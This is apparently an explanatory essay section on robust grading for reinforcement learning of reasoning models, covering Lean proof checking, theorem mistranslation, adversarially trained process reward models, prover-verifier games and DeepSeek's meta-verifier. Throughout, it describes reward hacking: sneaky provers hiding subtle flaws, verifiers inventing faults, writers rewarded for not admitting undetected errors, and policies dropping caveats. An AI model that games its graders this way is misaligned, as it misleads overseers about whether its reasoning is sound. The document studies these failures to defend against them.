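Training can reward a false step only if the grader approves it. If a grader approved exactly the sound steps, premise 2 of the objection would be false, and harder training would improve the reasoning instead of its appearance. Formal proof checking comes closest to such a grader. Where nobody can write a formal proof, developers have trained graders against models trained to fool them, used graders to check other graders, and combined step scores with checks of the final answer.

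### Proofs that a program checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof. To use a known theorem, the writer must prove every condition it requires.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, describe an error that Lean would have stopped. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to decide whether the sum of

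(−1)^⌊√n⌋ / √n

over n = 1, 2, 3, … converges, where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. The model cited the alternating series test, which requires the sign to switch at every term. Here the signs come in runs: three minuses, then five pluses, then seven minuses. A PRM that the researchers had trained to catch subtle errors accepted the step. In Lean, the model could not have used the test without proving that the signs alternate, and no such proof exists.

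The researchers' comment on this example is also wrong in saying that the series converges conditionally. Each run of terms with the same sign adds up to about 2 in absolute value, so the running total keeps swinging by about 2 and the series diverges.

A policy that earns its reward from Lean gains nothing by sounding convincing. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that systems such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek trained with RL, now find far more valid formal proofs with the same amount of computation. Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If people write the theorem in Lean beforehand, a policy can cheat only through a bug in the software or a careless setup. For example, the word "sorry" tells Lean to temporarily accept a gap in a proof, so the trainer has to reject any proof that contains it.

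### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean checks the theorem in the file, but someone first has to translate that theorem from ordinary language. Small changes in translation can alter its meaning. "Every number has a larger one" is true, but reordering its parts can give "some number is larger than every number", which is false. A mistranslation can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If it adds a condition that nothing satisfies, such as x < x, the theorem is true whatever it claims. If a policy wrote its own statements and earned a reward for each accepted proof, the reward would push it towards statements like that.

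Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean and measured how often the translations were wrong. The most successful system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could revise its drafts after reading Lean's error messages. It produced 198 statements that compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well formed. Two language models judged 67 of these unfaithful to the textbook, and most of the human reviewers agreed on 54 of them, so at least 27% of the statements that compiled said something different from the original.

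Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiling statements, but the judges rejected nearly half of the statements that made up that gain. Compiling was a proxy for a correct translation, and revising a draft until it compiled optimized for that proxy.

The same thing can happen when Lean checks individual steps. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts found that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 of those 22, the student had made a small slip, such as omitting a transpose so that two matrices' dimensions no longer matched. These steps could not compile as written, so the system silently corrected them, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. If Lean then proved all 12 corrected steps, about one in ten of the incorrect steps would pass, even though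 Lean's kernel had made no mistake.

Newer models translate much better. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one attempt at each statement, and GPT-5.2, as judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own. A closer review found translation errors in only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work, but the same review procedure had agreed well with human reviewers on earlier cases.

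Another way to check a translation is to test its consequences. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, have a language model list claims that should follow from the original statement and claims that should imply it, then use Lean to test whether the translation has the same relations to them. Their method caught 89.6% of the known mistranslations in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful translations. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3% of the mistranslations. Using the method's score to choose among candidate translations reduced the mistranslation rate by 47%. This score is a proxy too, and a policy trained on it could learn to make errors that the listed claims don't test. Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that their method can't detect a translation that differs from the original only in its notational conventions.

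Formal proof leaves a much smaller gap than a PRM, because a person who doubts the result has to read only the theorem, which is usually far shorter than its proof. But this works only when people can state precisely what they want. They can do so in mathematics and some software, but not for a decision such as whether to email the bolt supplier.

### Graders that train against an opponent

Most PRMs learn from a fixed set of labelled steps, which may not include the errors that a policy later learns to make. Juneja and colleagues instead trained a PRM against a second model, the generator, whose task was to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the PRM would not detect.

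| Result of the rewriting | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, PRM accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong step, PRM rejects it | 0 | +1 |
| Step still correct, PRM accepts it | −1 | +1 |
| Step still correct, PRM rejects it | −1 | −1 |

The generator and the PRM started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and took turns training. Half of the PRM's examples were original correct steps, and the rest came from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM would still detect the generator's earlier tricks.

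The generator's errors became subtler. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The question is how likely the second roll is to show a 2. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly found a chance of 1/3 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, then took the plain average, 1/4. The arithmetic in that step is correct, but an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the answer is 2/9.

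Juneja and colleagues then used the PRM's scores to train a 12-billion-parameter policy with RL. The policy's average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 46.4% before training to 49.8% after training on known answers, 52.5% with a more conventionally trained PRM, and 56.9% with the adversarially trained PRM. They also used their PRM to guide four models, including the original version of this policy, as they solved problems, and report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best conventional PRM. Their published scores give about 2.3 points if each benchmark counts equally.

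Adversarial training closes only the gaps that the generator can find. A program compares each rewritten step with the original to decide whether it is wrong, and requires the new step to be similar in wording and between half and twice as long. The generator therefore never produces an empty reply, a long repetitive text or an unrelated solved problem, all exploits that policies discovered in other training runs. The PRM also kept missing theorems used without their conditions, as in the alternating series example. The researchers suspect that their generator was too weak to invent such errors. Consistent with this, enlarging the generator improved the results more than enlarging the PRM did.

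On SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, models scored 1 to 2 points higher when guided by this PRM than by the conventional one. In a chemistry problem, it caught a failure to convert centimeters to meters. The method needs worked solutions to corrupt and a program that can detect when a change has made a step wrong, so it would be hard to use for business advice.

### Solutions written to be checked

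A trainer can train the policy to write solutions that a grader can check, as well as improving the grader. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They rewarded a large model, the prover, for correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, scored highly when the prover was in a "helpful" role, and for highly scored solutions with wrong answers when it was in a "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the provers so far. The verifier scored whole solutions rather than individual steps, and its training labels came from known answers.

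The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually mostly unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. When the helpful prover trained with the verifier, people judged its solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, and it solved more problems than that model. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correct answers.

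The sneaky prover improved too. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to contain a single subtle flaw, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. People got worse at spotting these errors over the rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of their study had design flaws. A sneaky prover is useful in training because the next verifier can learn from its tricks, but it also shows what a policy would produce if trained the same way against people's judgment.

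In one direct test of Goodhart's law, researchers rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then trained a new verifier on the results and repeated the process. In later rounds, the prover generally needed more updates before its accuracy collapsed, and some verifiers were robust enough that no collapse occurred within 8,000 updates. This is good evidence that retraining a verifier on a prover's exploits narrows the gap. However, people were no better at judging the solutions produced this way, and the method requires known answers to identify which solutions fooled the verifier.

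How robust the verifier became depended on its size. In separate attacks, new provers found no exploits after the first round in verifiers trained with a hundredth of the prover's computation, but verifiers trained with a thousandth remained exploitable for several more rounds. In the main training, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

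Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by separating solving from explaining. They trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them. The translator received a smaller reward for a convincing explanation when the solver's answer was wrong. On a test of grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original method. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the explanations easier to check.

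Separating the two jobs moves the pressure from the solver's reasoning to the explanation. This helps if people only want to know whether the answer is right. But the text they check is then no longer the reasoning that produced the answer, so Byrnes's complaint about printouts applies again.

### A check on the checker

A grader that explains its verdict can cheat in another way, by reaching the right verdict for invented reasons. DeepSeek ran into this problem when Shao and colleagues trained a model to judge mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Their verifier lists the faults in a proof, then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. During RL, the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to an expert's. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score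 and making up the faults.

Shao and colleagues added a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults listed in the verifier's analysis exist and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the quality scores, so some of the improvement may come from analyses that score higher without being better.

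Checking a fault that someone has pointed out is easier than finding one, so a meta-verifier that checks the verifier's work is worthwhile. It guards well against reports of faults that aren't real, but much less well against faults the verifier misses. To find missed faults, Shao and colleagues sample many analyses of each proof and have the meta-verifier examine the faults listed in each, much as ScalePRM relies on repetition to label steps. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels produced this way completely replaced human ones.

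The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. The proof-writing model also had to assess its own proof. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score that the writer gives itself, and m the meta-verification score for its self-assessment, a correctly formatted answer earns

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

The table gives the reward in four cases, assuming m = 1.

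| Proof | Verifier's score | Writer's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the verifier notices | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, and the verifier notices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The formula rewards the writer for admitting a fault only if the verifier detects it. If the verifier misses the fault, the writer loses 0.24 by admitting it, because calling the proof perfect would earn 1.00.

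For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues generated many proofs, refined the best ones, and stopped when a proof passed 64 out of 64 checks. Suppose each check misses a particular flaw 90% of the time. If the checks were independent, the flawed proof would pass all 64 about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). A sound proof that each check wrongly rejects 1% of the time would pass all 64 about 53% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognize the flaw at all, more checks won't catch it.

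Human experts then graded the final proofs. The model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems from the 2025 IMO, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These grades are much stronger evidence than the meta-verifier's ratings because they came from people rather than from a model whose scores had served as the training reward. DeepSeek had earlier given up on PRMs partly because they needed constant retraining, but here it did that work and improved the verifier in every round.

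Training now pushes the proof writer toward faults that neither the verifier nor the meta-verifier recognizes. The proof writer started each round from the verifier's own parameters, so the two probably share blind spots, and Kirchner and colleagues' results with equally large models are a reason to worry about this. Shao and colleagues tested the approach only on mathematics. It could extend to any field where experts agree on whether an alleged fault is real, but agreement was hard to reach even on the olympiad solutions in ProcessBench.

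### Step scores together with an answer check

A step grader and an answer check can cover for each other only when they make different mistakes. Three examples from Juneja and colleagues show how far this goes. One has already appeared. In another, a model evaluates (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1 by canceling x − 1, which means dividing by zero, and gets 5. (The researchers count 5 as the right answer, although strictly it is only the value that the expression approaches.) The last is a proof that

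a/(1 + a²) + b/(1 + b²) + c/(1 + c²) ≤ 3/2

for positive numbers that add up to 3. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which requires the function x/(1 + x²) to be concave, but this function is concave only up to √3. The conclusion is still true, since no term can exceed 1/2.

| Invalid step | Adversarially trained PRM | Answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Canceling x − 1 at x = 1 | Rejects | Accepts |
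| Alternating series test on runs of equal signs | Accepts | Rejects, if the key is right |
| Jensen's inequality outside its range | Accepts | Accepts |

Combining the checks would stop the first two errors but not the third, because the conclusion is true and the error is a kind the PRM misses. A policy trained on both rewards would get the most reward from solutions like this. The gap is smaller, since hidden errors do less harm when the answer is right, but the reasoning still can't be trusted.

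How the trainer combines the two signals also matters. Kirchner and colleagues compared two rules. The first, simpler rule gave the helpful prover the verifier's score if its answer was right and a fixed penalty if it was wrong. The second gave −1 to any solution that scored below average. If a solution scored above average, the prover gained the difference for a right answer and lost it for a wrong one. A wrong solution that scored 2 points above average therefore got −2, lower than the −1 for an unconvincing one. The second rule worked better. The researchers suspect that under the first, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognize errors.

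*Stop Summation* still provides the best direct evidence for combining step and answer rewards, since adding some known answers prevented a collapse and raised accuracy. Checking against those answers ruled out replies that did no work, while the step scores gave feedback on problems without known answers. Juneja and colleagues compared their PRM with answer rewards but report no run that used both. But adding outcome rewards can bring back the multi-step hacks that MONA removes if the policy can influence the outcome measure.

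### Law and compliance

In fields without answer keys or formal proofs, the available graders are weaker. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on 967 pairs of answers, more than half of them on law, policy and compliance. These models score whole answers, not steps. For the legal and policy questions, two attorneys drafted or revised the sound answers. A language model then rewrote each one to introduce a single fault, such as an unsupported authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a deleted caveat, while keeping its length and structure.

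The reward models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Each model did much worse on some kinds of fault. One scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time when the other answer had been rewritten to remove necessary caveats, so a policy trained on its scores would learn to leave such caveats out. Larger models were not always more accurate, since a 20-billion-parameter model had a lower average than two much smaller ones.

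Training on examples of the faults usually helped only a little. Liu and colleagues therefore edited the last layer of each model, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. They estimated which features distinguished the faulty answers that had fooled the model from the sound ones, and reduced their weight. On the kinds of fault they targeted, the model that had trouble with caveats preferred the sound answer in 82.9% of pairs after the edit, up from 46.5%. Training on examples raised it only to 54.3%. On other kinds of fault, the eight models improved by about 1 point on average. The edit mostly fixes faults that someone has already identified, and a benchmark of fixed answers can't show which new faults a policy would learn to exploit if it were trained against the edited model.
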